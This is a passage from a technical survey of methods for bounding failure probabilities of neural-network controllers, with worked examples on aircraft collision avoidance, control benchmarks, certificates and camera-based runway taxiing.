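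The figure of 0.000127 from the earlier ACAS Xu simulations is not comparable with these bounds because it comes from a different system and is an average over many encounters, most of them harmless. The 0.0605 figure applies to the worst starting state under a pessimistic model of the pilot. As a probability of failure on demand, it would fall in the SIL 1 band, although aviation has its own standards and a SIL refers to the average, not the worst case.

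The calculation also had a practical use during development, since it exposed an error in the way the networks had been generated.

### The assumed pilot and intruder

The bound depends on a simple model of both aircraft. In each second after a climb advisory, the own aircraft accelerates upwards with probability 0.8 and downwards with probability 0.2, and it responds one second late. The intruder accelerates up, down or not at all, each with probability 1/3. Katz and colleagues call the response model conservative, and few pilots would accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

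In another respect the model is optimistic, because each second's error is independent of the last. The probability of accelerating the wrong way for ten seconds in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A real crew may do so deliberately. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control, which had contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. If one crew in fifty ignored the advisory throughout and this always led to a near collision, the bound would rise from 0.0605 to

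0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0605 = 0.079.

As with the two-channel safety device, a small share of persistent failures matters more than a large number of independent ones. An engineer could add the crew's disposition to the state, with values such as "complies" and "ignores", but this would increase the number of cells. Intervals for the nine probabilities, like those for wind gusts, would cover errors in the individual figures, but they would have to be very wide to cover persistent behaviour of this kind.

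The model also assumes that the time to horizontal conflict falls by one second every second, so it doesn't cover intruders that turn. It gives the network exact altitudes and rates, whereas the real ACAS X averages its scores over several possible states because its sensors are imperfect. The runway case deals with errors in a controller's perception.

### Proofs without probabilities

Other researchers have studied whether a collision is possible at all with these networks. Julian and Kochenderfer bounded the accelerations of both aircraft and calculated every situation that could follow. They proved that VerticalCAS networks with three inputs avoid near collisions with an intruder in level flight, as long as the accelerations stay within the assumed limits. The proof can fail with wider limits, and it is hopeless if the pilot may go the wrong way at any moment, because a single sequence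 of accelerations that leads to a near collision is enough to defeat it, however improbable that sequence is.

A collision found by a yes-or-no analysis is more serious when the assumptions are mild. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided the possible near collisions into 1.27 million sets and worked backwards from each, running the networks on rounded inputs to see which advisories could have led there. Within a minute they found near collisions that also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, the own aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network's advisory turned it back.

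Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran saw an average of 17 near collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, or one in 88,000. With changing altitude, the rate was one in 21 million. In the simulated near collisions at equal altitude, the own aircraft never flew faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision at 882. The networks came from an early prototype, so these results do not apply to any ACAS X system in service. They do show that a controller can itself cause danger in some encounters even when near collisions are rare on average in simulation. A probability bound for each cell would expose such encounters if the cells were small enough.

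### The cost of each additional input

Halving a cell's width along each of four inputs produces 16 cells, and along each of n inputs it produces 2ⁿ. Adaptive splitting slows this growth, since halving the width of the cells along a boundary between two advisories multiplies their number by about eight for four inputs, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space. The growth is still exponential in the number of inputs. The shortcut of checking corners first also becomes unworkable with many inputs, because a cell with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners.

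The full model adds one input to the restricted model, the intruder's vertical rate. This raised the time for finding the possible advisories from 5.5 to 656 seconds, and the time for value iteration from under two hours on five cores to ten days on nine. Both increases are more than a hundredfold. The turn advisories of ACAS Xu depend on six continuous inputs instead of four, and at the same rate of growth, analysing them would take around 500 years on the same machine. This extrapolation is crude, since the thresholds and processors differed between the two runs, but it suggests that faster computers alone will not be enough. The method as it stands cannot handle controllers that receive images, which have thousands of inputs.

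The verifier is also a limitation, because such tools work best on small networks with simple units, but it is probably now the less serious obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the original checks of single-output properties of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition used 186 of these checks as a benchmark and allowed 116 seconds for each. Verifiers are also starting to compute probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents bounds on how often a randomly chosen input leads an ACAS Xu network to a wrong advisory. These bounds apply to one decision at a time, but a near collision results from dozens of decisions in a row.

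### Rounding the inputs

Changing the controller can also remove the uncertainty about advisories. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) round every input to the nearest grid point and compare the network with the lookup table at every grid point. A small additional table stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong, so the combined system agrees with the original table at every point on the grid.

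For the open-source vertical system, the networks were right at 97.8% of the points, and the networks and corrections together took up 223 megabytes. For the horizontal system, the figures were 99.65% and 4.8 megabytes. Both sizes are small enough for current avionics hardware. The real systems are much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion points in each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in the open-source horizontal system. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the table into a diagram of yes-or-no decisions instead of using networks.

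Rounding would simplify the probabilistic check considerably. Each grid point determines the advisory for a box around it, so if each cell fits inside one of these boxes, the program needs no verifier and the outer maximum covers only one advisory. The network can then be of any size or type. The aircraft still move continuously, so the inner maximum over merged states remains, and it was by far the larger source of error in the experiments. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table is safe. The table is optimal only for its own model of pilots and intruders, and rounding replaces the interpolation between grid points that the original tables use.

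*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes interval MDPs that merge states and store a separate set of probabilities for each coordinate of the next state. In tests with up to four dimensions, these took up to 23 times less memory than interval MDPs with joint probabilities. The method does not check a neural policy, and it assumes that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state and action. VerticalCAS violates this assumption because the same random acceleration changes both an aircraft's vertical rate and its altitude within the same second.

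## Control benchmarks: refined abstractions and certificates

Katz and colleagues divided the whole input space of the aircraft networks into cells, and the number of cells grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Other researchers have tried to use fewer groups of states, or no finite model at all, and tested their methods on small control and planning benchmarks such as balancing a pole or stacking blocks. These benchmarks are not infrastructure deployments, but a learned controller for a pump or a floodgate would also have too many states to list.

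### Controllers whose actuators may fail

A motor may ignore a command or carry it out twice. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, an algorithm that bounds the probability that a neural controller fails when its actuator has such faults. The network picks an action based on the exact state, a fault model gives the probability of each possible actuator response, and a deterministic equation gives the next state. In the experiments, the actuator executed each action twice with probability 0.2.

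For a single start state, the calculation is easy. Each step has two outcomes, so seven steps have at most 2⁷ = 128 paths, and a program can add up the probabilities of those that reach failure. But there are infinitely many start states, so MOSAIC follows boxes of states instead. It repeats three operations:

1. It splits a box into parts in which the network always picks the same action, much as the aircraft study split its cells.
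2. For each part and each outcome of the fault model, it computes a new box that contains all possible next states.
3. It treats the new boxes in the same way until it reaches the time limit or a box touches the failure region.

The boxes form an MDP. The choices in each box are its parts, because the system's exact location within the box is unknown. The maximum failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability from every start state in the first box.

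In the aircraft analysis, the possible next states overlapped several fixed cells, and the calculation had to use the most dangerous one. MOSAIC avoids this error by fitting a new box around the next states, but its boxes tend to grow because their sides must be parallel to the axes and the true set of next states rarely has that shape. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After seven such steps, the sides are 11 times as long, and the box may touch the failure region even if no state the system can reach does. MOSAIC therefore splits the start boxes with high bounds and recalculates from the smaller ones.

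Bacci and Parker tested a pendulum with two state variables and a pole-balancing cart with four. The networks had three layers of 64 units. For a seven-step horizon, the pendulum MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the calculation took roughly 50 minutes. The cart needed up to 75,000 states and about 30 minutes. The results map the bound across the start region and give no single figure for the whole region. The bound is zero in part of the pendulum's region and close to zero in large parts of the cart's.

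The fault model draws a new fault at each step, independently of the last, so representing a motor that stays broken would require an additional state variable. The model also cannot represent wind gusts and similar disturbances, because they have infinitely many possible values. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds the probability of moving from one region to another.

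### Bounds for randomised neural policies

A policy that randomises creates a different problem, because its action probabilities vary from state to state. The usual final layer turns the network's scores z into probabilities by the softmax formula

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all actions. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the lowest and highest score of each action in a region and derive an interval for each probability. The result is an interval MDP.

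Suppose the pump station's network also receives the water level, and for some range of levels its score lies between 2 and 3 for "repair" and between 0 and 0.5 for "run on". The probability of repair is lowest when the scores are 2 and 0.5:

e² / (e² + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82.

It is highest, at about 0.95, when they are 3 and 0. If the water level stays in this range, a station with one working pump has a probability between 0.018 and 0.027 of failing within two days. If the program had recorded only that both actions are possible, the bounds on this probability would be 0.0149 and 0.0975.

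To keep the intervals narrow, the program splits a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount within any part. It first evaluates the network at 1,000 random points in the region. If an action's probability varies too much among these points, the program splits the region without computing exact limits for the scores, since computing them takes far longer. The sampled points also help determine where to split.

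The method covers rectangles, octagons and more general shapes. Bacci and Parker used networks with two hidden layers of up to 64 units and a time limit of three hours, which allowed 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for a car's cruise control and six for a pendulum. The best bounds were 0 for the ball, 0.031 for the car and 0.057 for the pendulum. These are some of the results for the car, all for the same task:

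| Shape | Permitted spread | Reuse of earlier regions | Bound on collision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagon | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Rectangle | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Rectangle | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

"Reuse" means that when a new region lies inside an earlier one, the program continues from the earlier region. This saves time but includes states the car cannot reach.

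The bound falls by a factor of 20 from the first row to the last, and only the analysis has changed. The method gives no lower bound on the failure probability, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.031. For the ball with the larger start region, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 with reuse and 0.006 without it. Octagons showed that failure is impossible in this case, so all of the 0.63 was due to error in the abstraction.

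The short horizon matters even more. The bound can be as low as 0.031 only because the seven steps end before a collision that no controller can prevent. The lead car drives at 28 metres per second. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. At the closest distance and highest speed, it needs 8 metres to lose its excess speed and has only 3, so it hits the lead car after about 0.84 seconds even under full braking.

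### Groups that follow the question

Boxes and cells record the system's state in fine detail, whether or not that detail matters for safety. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) starts with only two groups of states, safe and unsafe, and adds distinctions as needed. It defines the groups by predicates, linear conditions on the state variables such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same group. The variables are bounded integers, and there is no time limit.

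For a group g, the abstraction takes the worst case over the states s that it contains:

V(g) = max over s in g of Σ pᵢ · V(gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the group that outcome i reaches if the network chooses the action in s. A solver that can reason about the network finds the possible combinations of groups. All outcomes must come from the same state s, which makes this rule tighter than the aircraft rule, where each outcome could assume its own worst starting point. If the model leaves something open besides chance, the maximum covers that as well.

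If the highest probability of failure in the abstraction is within the limit, the network meets the requirement. Otherwise, the program has a counterexample, which is a start group and a set of choices that together give a probability above the limit. The counterexample may be spurious, meaning it exists only because the groups are too coarse. To find out, the program collects the most probable paths to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether the real system could follow them. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

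A water tank example shows what can go wrong. The probability that the tank runs dry or overflows must be at most 5%, and its level starts between 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

**The path is physically impossible.** The initial abstraction puts all safe levels in one group. Because a tank at level 1 can run dry in one step, the abstraction also allows this from level 5. The program works backwards from the failure, finds which levels can lead to it in the real system, and adds a predicate such as "level ≤ 1".

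**The path requires an action the network does not take.** Suppose a path to failure requires the controller to open the outlet at level 3. The network keeps the outlet shut at level 3 but opens it at level 8, and both levels are in the same group. The program adds a predicate that separates the two levels.

The paths have different start states. The inlet fails with probability 0.03, and a tank that started at level 4 then runs dry. The outlet jams with probability 0.04, and a tank that started at level 6 then overflows. If both levels are in one start group, the abstraction adds the two probabilities and gets 0.07, which exceeds the limit. No tank starts at both levels, so the true worst case is 0.04. Splitting the start group corrects the overestimate.

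**Either failure is physically possible from the same start state, but not under this network.** A tank at level 5 could run dry or overflow, depending on how the controller responds to the fault. If this network's responses let the tank run dry only from level 4 and overflow only from level 6, the two probabilities again belong to different start states and should not be added. The program splits the start group here too.

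The program runs the physical checks first because they do not involve the network and so take less computation. The final check is incomplete because it tests only one selection of paths, so the program may reject a real counterexample and split a group unnecessarily. This takes extra time but does not make the answer wrong. Every split separates at least two states, and the number of states is finite, so the program eventually finishes, given enough time and memory.

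The program can also vary the permitted probability step by step to narrow down the true value from both sides. This gives the user a lower bound, which the interval method does not provide.

### Results for blocks, puzzles and trucks

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and network, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes for each. In one task, a robot stacks blocks that may fall onto the table, and too many blocks on the table count as failure. The others involve a sliding puzzle whose tiles may slip into forbidden positions and a truck that may drop a package when it carries more than one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. These are some of the results:

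| Task | Units per layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Sliding puzzle | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |
| Truck | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

The program narrowed the range to 0.05 or less in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of those 16, the network fails with a probability of at least about 0.95, and no case has an upper bound below 0.19. The experiments therefore show that the method can expose bad policies, but not how it performs on good ones. A good policy may well be harder to check, because its failure probability may be spread over many improbable paths. Long lists of paths were already a bottleneck in these experiments, where six of the eight cases that required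 more than 10,000 paths ran out of time or memory.

Filtering out impossible actions before the network chooses made training easier but verification harder. Verification remained unfinished in nine of the 13 cases with such a filter.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five standard model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, with each neuron as part of the model. Together, the model checkers solved one case, which had six blocks and a network with 16 units per layer. Storm took 180 seconds on it, while the new method took under 80. Some of these tools do not accept real-valued variables, so the researchers had to round the neurons' values, and the rounded network may behave differently from the original.

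This is a poor result for direct encodings, but it doesn't apply to COOL-MC, which leaves the network outside the model and queries it for actions. Storm listed the reachable states explicitly in the one case it solved, so COOL-MC could presumably have solved that case too. In the other cases, the comparison doesn't show whether the obstacle was the number of states or the encoding of the network.

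An infrastructure model needs a deadline. One could provide it by adding the year as another integer variable, as in the bridge model, but the program would then probably need many more predicates.

### A certificate instead of a finite model

A supermartingale certificate does not require grouping states. It is a function V that assigns each state a nonnegative number, and the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next. If V is small at the start and large in every failed state, failure is improbable.

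Take a water level that rises by 1 with probability 0.3 and falls by 1 with probability 0.7, and stays at 0 once it gets there. It starts at 2, and the basin overflows at 10. Let V(x) = (7/3)ˣ. At any level above 0, the expected value after one step is

0.3 × (7/3) × V(x) + 0.7 × (3/7) × V(x) = 0.7 × V(x) + 0.3 × V(x) = V(x).

The average of V over all possible runs therefore never exceeds its initial value, V(2) ≈ 5.44. Now stop each run when it reaches 10, where V is about 4,784. If a share q of the runs ends there, these runs alone contribute 4,784 × q to the average, so

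q ≤ V(2)/V(10) = (3/7)⁸ ≈ 0.00114.

This holds without any time limit. The exact probability is 0.00093. The bound differs because it ignores the runs that end at 0, where V is still 1. Subtracting 1 from V everywhere gives the exact value.

A valid certificate can also be very loose. The function V(x) = x qualifies because the level falls by 0.4 on average, but it only shows that the failure probability is at most 2/10 = 0.2. The tightest certificate is the failure probability itself as a function of the state, so searching for a certificate means approximating this function from above.

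Uncertain probabilities are easy to include. If the operator knows only that the level rises with a probability of at most 0.35, the function (13/7)ˣ is a valid certificate for every probability up to that limit, and the bound is (7/13)⁸ ≈ 0.0071. But the condition must hold at every level. If the water usually rose at level 7 under a learned controller, neither function would be a certificate for that controller, however well it handled the other levels.

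For systems that eventually fail, a weaker condition gives a bound with a deadline. If V is at least 1 in the failed states and its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of failure within T steps is at most

V(start) + c · T.

For the pump station with constant repair, suppose V is 0 when two pumps work, 0.0189 when one works and 1 at total failure. The expected value of V then rises by about 0.00038 a day, whether one or two pumps are working. If the station starts with one working pump, the bound on the probability of total failure within 30 days is 0.0189 + 30 × 0.00038 ≈ 0.030. The exact probability is 0.029.

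### Training and checking a certificate

When a neural network controls a system, V can rarely be written as a formula like (7/3)ˣ. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, therefore train a second network to serve as V. They place a grid over the state space and penalise this network wherever V is negative, is too small in an unsafe state, or rises in expectation. During training, they estimate the expected value by averaging V over randomly sampled next states.

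These penalties do not favour a tight certificate over a loose one like V(x) = x. Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate the system and add a penalty when the guaranteed probability of staying safe is lower than the simulated one. This penalty raised the guaranteed probability by 47.5% on average. The simulations only guide the training, so an error in them cannot make an invalid certificate pass the check.

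To cover the points between grid points, the check uses limits on how fast each function can change. Suppose V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the controller's action by at most 3, and the next state by at most 1.5 per unit of change in the state or action. A shift of one unit in the state then changes the next state by up to 1.5 × (1 + 3) = 6, and V at the next state by up to 12. Adding the change of up to 2 in V at the current state gives 14. If every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, the expected value of V must fall by at least 14 × 0.01 = 0.14 at each grid point to guarantee that it doesn't rise at any state nearby. If the check fails, the program adds the states where it failed to the training data, refines the grid and trains again.

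A required fall of 0.14 per step is far too much for a function that is supposed to lie between 0 and 1 in the safe states. Lowering it to 0.001 takes a grid 140 times finer in each direction, which means about 20,000 times as many points for two state variables and 380 million times as many for four. Certificates avoid the finite model, but checking them on a grid still takes a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A network V that changes slowly with the state allows a coarser grid, as does a controller whose actions change slowly.

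The margin also makes the condition impossible to satisfy at every safe grid point, because V has a lowest point somewhere and its expected value cannot fall any further from there. In the basin example, the condition would fail at level 0. The theorem that Zhi and colleagues state for this check includes no exception for such a point, and it is unclear how their certificates without a time limit could have passed the check. A deadline removes the problem, since V may then rise by c per step. The margin is added to c, though even 0.001 per step adds up to 1 after a thousand steps.

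*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a type of certificate that includes the necessary exception. The system must reach a target region while avoiding an unsafe one, and V has to fall only outside the target. V is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, so by the same argument as for the basin, the probability of entering the unsafe region before reaching the target is at most 1/λ. The method also divides a long task into shorter ones and multiplies their guarantees. Three consecutive tasks that each succeed with a probability of at least 0.99 give at least 0.97 for the whole task. The paper tests the method in a simulated set of nine rooms with random disturbances. The method trains the controller together with its certificate, which makes a suitable certificate easier to find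 but does not help an operator who already has a controller.

### Results with noisy sensors

Zhi and colleagues tested a pendulum, a cart with a pole and two other standard control problems, adding random noise to the state that the controller receives. When the noise was low, they could sometimes prove that failure was impossible. For two of the systems, this required a relaxed condition that looks two steps ahead and lets V rise temporarily. In the probabilistic version, the relaxed condition reduced training time by 25% on average. However, it loosens the bounds, because the limit on the failure probability is then at least twice the value of V at the start.

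With the ordinary condition, training a certificate that limits the failure probability took an average of 280 to 2,319 seconds, depending on the system. In the published graphs, the bounds are consistent with the simulations, but they are averages over 10,000 random start states. If the bound is 0.001 for 99% of the start states and 0.5 for the rest, the average is only 0.006. The aircraft study reported the figure for the worst cell, which is more useful for a safety requirement.

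Failing to find a certificate does not show whether the controller satisfies the property. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, discusses recent theorems showing that, for certain properties, a certificate must exist if the property holds. Even then, training may not find it. Abate regards certificates as an alternative where finite abstractions become too large, and describes how to extend them to requirements other than safety, such as repeatedly returning to a desired state.

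### Horizon, randomness and size

The published experiments differ in what they treat as random and how far ahead they look:

| Method | Horizon | Source of randomness | State variables | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 7 steps | actuator faults | 2 or 4, continuous | 30 to 50 minutes |
| Interval MDPs for randomised policies | 6 to 20 steps | the policy's own choices | 2 to 4, continuous | 1 to 176 minutes |
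| Predicate abstraction | unlimited | outcomes of actions | integers with fixed limits | 18 seconds to 10.6 hours, half unfinished |
| Certificates of Zhi and colleagues | unlimited or fixed | sensor noise | continuous | 5 to 39 minutes |

A pump controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and 20 steps cover only 100 minutes. If one could prove that the system always returns to its start region after 20 steps, the annual failure probability would be at most 5,256 times the bound for those 20 steps. To guarantee an annual failure probability below 1%, the 20-step bound would have to be about two in a million. The interval method gave no bounds between 0 and 0.006, so only a bound of 0, which would prove that failure is impossible, would be low enough.

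Certificates are the most promising of these methods for long horizons, because the length of the horizon does not affect the size of the calculation. They scale poorly with the number of state variables, at least when the check uses a grid. Predicate abstraction could handle many variables better if only a few conditions matter for safety, but it currently requires integer variables, and Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous ones to future work.

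Only Zhi and colleagues give the controller inaccurate observations of the state. The noise they add is independent from step to step, so their certificates do not cover a dirty sensor that errs in the same direction for hours.

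## Runway taxiing: a controller that sees through a camera

A program has to work out the aircraft's position from a camera image, whereas even a noisy gauge measures the quantity the controller needs. On a taxiway, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A simple hand-written controller then steers left, right or straight on. Only the perception is learned, so the steering rule fits easily into a Markov model.

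In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely an aircraft with a camera-based controller is to leave the taxiway. Their results apply to a model of an industrial partner's system, which was at an early stage.

### Why the images can't go into the model

COOL-MC would query the network once in every state, but a state such as "one metre left of the centre line, heading straight" doesn't correspond to a single image. The picture changes with the sun, the rain, the markings on the tarmac and the dirt on the lens. Even at 100 × 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with about 24,000 digits. Most of them are noise, and nobody can list the ones a real camera would produce or say how often each would occur.

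TaxiNet's inputs are pixels, and no equation turns a range of positions into a range of images, so the cells from the aircraft study don't help here either.

### From labelled images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network in the model with measured error probabilities. The model divides the aircraft's true position into five bands. The middle band extends 1.6 metres to either side of the centre line, and the outer bands end at 8 metres, where the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The heading is straight (within about 12 degrees), left or right (up to about 35 degrees). There are only 15 combinations of position and heading, plus the error states.

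The next step requires images whose true position is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 of them and counted its answers. The result is a confusion matrix, a table of true values against estimated ones. This is the one for the heading:

| True heading | Network estimates straight | Network estimates left | Network estimates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
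| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. The network classifies an aircraft heading straight as heading straight with probability 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. It classifies a left heading correctly 96% of the time but a right heading only 52%, perhaps because of the camera's position.

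Let α(s, ŝ) be the probability that the network estimates ŝ when the true state is s, and let a(ŝ) be the controller's action for that estimate. The aircraft then moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ) · P(s, a(ŝ), s′),

where the sum runs over all estimates. This is the formula for a randomised policy, with the network's errors in place of the coin tosses.

Take a simplified controller that looks only at the heading, and suppose each turn shifts the heading by one band. The aircraft starts straight. With probability 0.304 the network sees it heading left, so the controller steers right, and now the aircraft really is heading right. With probability 0.107 the network again sees it heading left, and another turn to the right takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of this within two steps is 0.304 × 0.107 ≈ 0.033. The opposite failure has probability zero in the model,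 because the network never took a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images. (By the method used for the pump records, that count is compatible with a true probability of up to 0.18%.)

### What the taxiing model gives

The full model has a controller that uses both estimates, and the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Păsăreanu and colleagues asked PRISM for the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway and for the probability that its heading ever exceeds 35 degrees, within a fixed number of steps. They show the answers only as graphs. Solving their published code for three control steps gives these values:

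| Event | Without run-time check | With run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees | 0.0171 | 0.0076 |

The network estimates the heading incorrectly in 30% of all images, yet the failure probabilities are below 2%. One wrong estimate is evidently not enough to cause a failure, since the controller can correct the resulting turn at the next step if the new estimate is right.

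The horizon is short because a separate planner sets waypoints and the controller steers only from one to the next. But a taxi route has many such stretches. If it had 20, each three steps long and starting on the centre line, the aircraft would have about a 17% chance of leaving the taxiway, or 8% with the run-time check. This network was not ready for use, and the partner later used the confusion matrices to help retrain it.

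Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool that turns the counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. They published these as graphs too, on scales that end at 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for the heading. The intervals were narrower with the run-time check. The tool could not get beyond three control steps within two hours, whereas PRISM, using fixed probabilities, took less than a tenth of a second for about 30. The intervals leave out every transition that never occurred in the data, so confusing left with right still has a probability of zero.

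### Rejecting doubtful images

The run-time check uses rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted from the network. The rules describe combinations of neuron values that tend to accompany estimates that are off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a combination, the system discards the image and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it hands control to the pilot or another fallback.

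Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass the check. The model therefore accepts each image with probability 0.821 and uses a new confusion matrix based only on the accepted images. Both failure probabilities fall by more than half. At each decision, the probability that the system gives up is 0.179³ ≈ 0.0057 if it stops after three rejections in a row, and about 0.0002 if it stops after five.

These last figures rest on the assumption that each new image is drawn independently from the test set. A camera pointed at the same wet tarmac a moment later will produce nearly the same image, and the check will probably reject it again. The real system would then call on the pilot more often than the model predicts.

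### Designing the controller around the errors

The TaxiNet study takes the controller as given. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of error measurement to design a controller. Their method, DeepDECS, starts with a Markov chain that models the system under perfect perception and leaves the controller's choices open. It then adds the network's measured errors and searches for choices that meet the requirements.

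In their main example, a mobile robot stops at a waypoint and a network predicts whether driving on would lead to a collision with another moving agent. A run-time check asks whether the network's confidence in its prediction, after calibration, is at least 0.8. Calinescu and colleagues counted the results on 49,000 test samples:

| True situation | Check passed: predicts collision | Check passed: predicts clear | Check failed: predicts collision | Check failed: predicts clear |
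|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The network is right in 95% of the cases that pass the check and in 56% of those that fail it. A controller that receives the result of the check can therefore give more weight to predictions that pass.

A simplified version of the robot model shows what this is worth. Each time the robot looks, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. The robot either drives on or waits and looks again. With the counts above, four simple rules give these results:

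| The robot waits if | Probability of collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0.20 | 0 |
| the network predicts a collision and the check passes | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| the network predicts a collision | 0.028 | 0.46 |
| the network predicts a collision or the check fails | 0.012 | 0.81 |

Calinescu and colleagues require the journey to be collision-free with a probability of at least 0.9, so only the last two rules qualify. The safer of the two takes longer. DeepDECS also evaluates rules that wait with some probability after each kind of prediction, and returns the controllers for which no alternative is both safer and faster.

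They prove that if no controller with perfect perception can meet a requirement, no controller that relies on the network can either, so an engineer can rule out hopeless designs before training anything. They also prove that adding another run-time check never makes the best available controller worse, since a controller need not use the result. They evaluated the method in simulations of this robot and of a partly automated car that has to keep its driver attentive.

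Retraining the network makes these counts outdated. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes measuring the updated network's errors and computing a new controller while the system is running.

### Three wrong frames in a row

A confusion matrix records how often the network is wrong, and the Markov chain draws a new error at every step, independently of the last one. For a camera, this independence is the method's weakest assumption, because whatever caused an error in one frame, such as a low sun or a long skid mark, is usually still there in the next.

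Suppose a network misreads 10% of all frames. Here are three ways in which this could come about:

| Pattern of errors | Three given frames all wrong | At least one of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame is wrong with probability 0.1, independently | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Low sun on 20% of days: error rate 42% on those days, 2% on others | 0.015 | 0.208 |
| After a wrong frame, the next is wrong with probability 0.7; after a correct one, with probability 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.159 |

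In the second row, the chance of three wrong frames is 0.2 × 0.42³ + 0.8 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.015. In the third row, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, or 49 times the figure for independent errors. A tester who collects images from many days and shuffles them gets the same confusion matrix in all three cases.

The last column shows the opposite effect. If a single wrong frame is enough to cause an accident, correlation makes accidents rarer because the errors come in clusters. The taxiing aircraft usually needs several errors in the same direction, so assuming independent errors probably underestimates the risk for TaxiNet. In the simplified heading example, suppose the visual conditions that caused the first error raise the chance of the same error at the next step from 0.107 to 0.5. The failure probability then rises from 0.033 to 0.152.

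Safety engineers for automated driving ran into the same problem. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for a car's perception system, observes that hazards come from sequences of wrong frames, while tests measure errors in single frames. For instance, a car that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The proposed safety case needs an explicit formula that links the error rate for single frames to the error rate for sequences, and this formula can differ between driving conditions.

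### Replies to the problem of correlated errors

The most direct way to handle the correlation is to include its cause in the state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures TaxiNet separately on bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as heading left. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. A single matrix for all images would average these error rates, and the chain would behave as if the lighting changed at random from one frame to the next.

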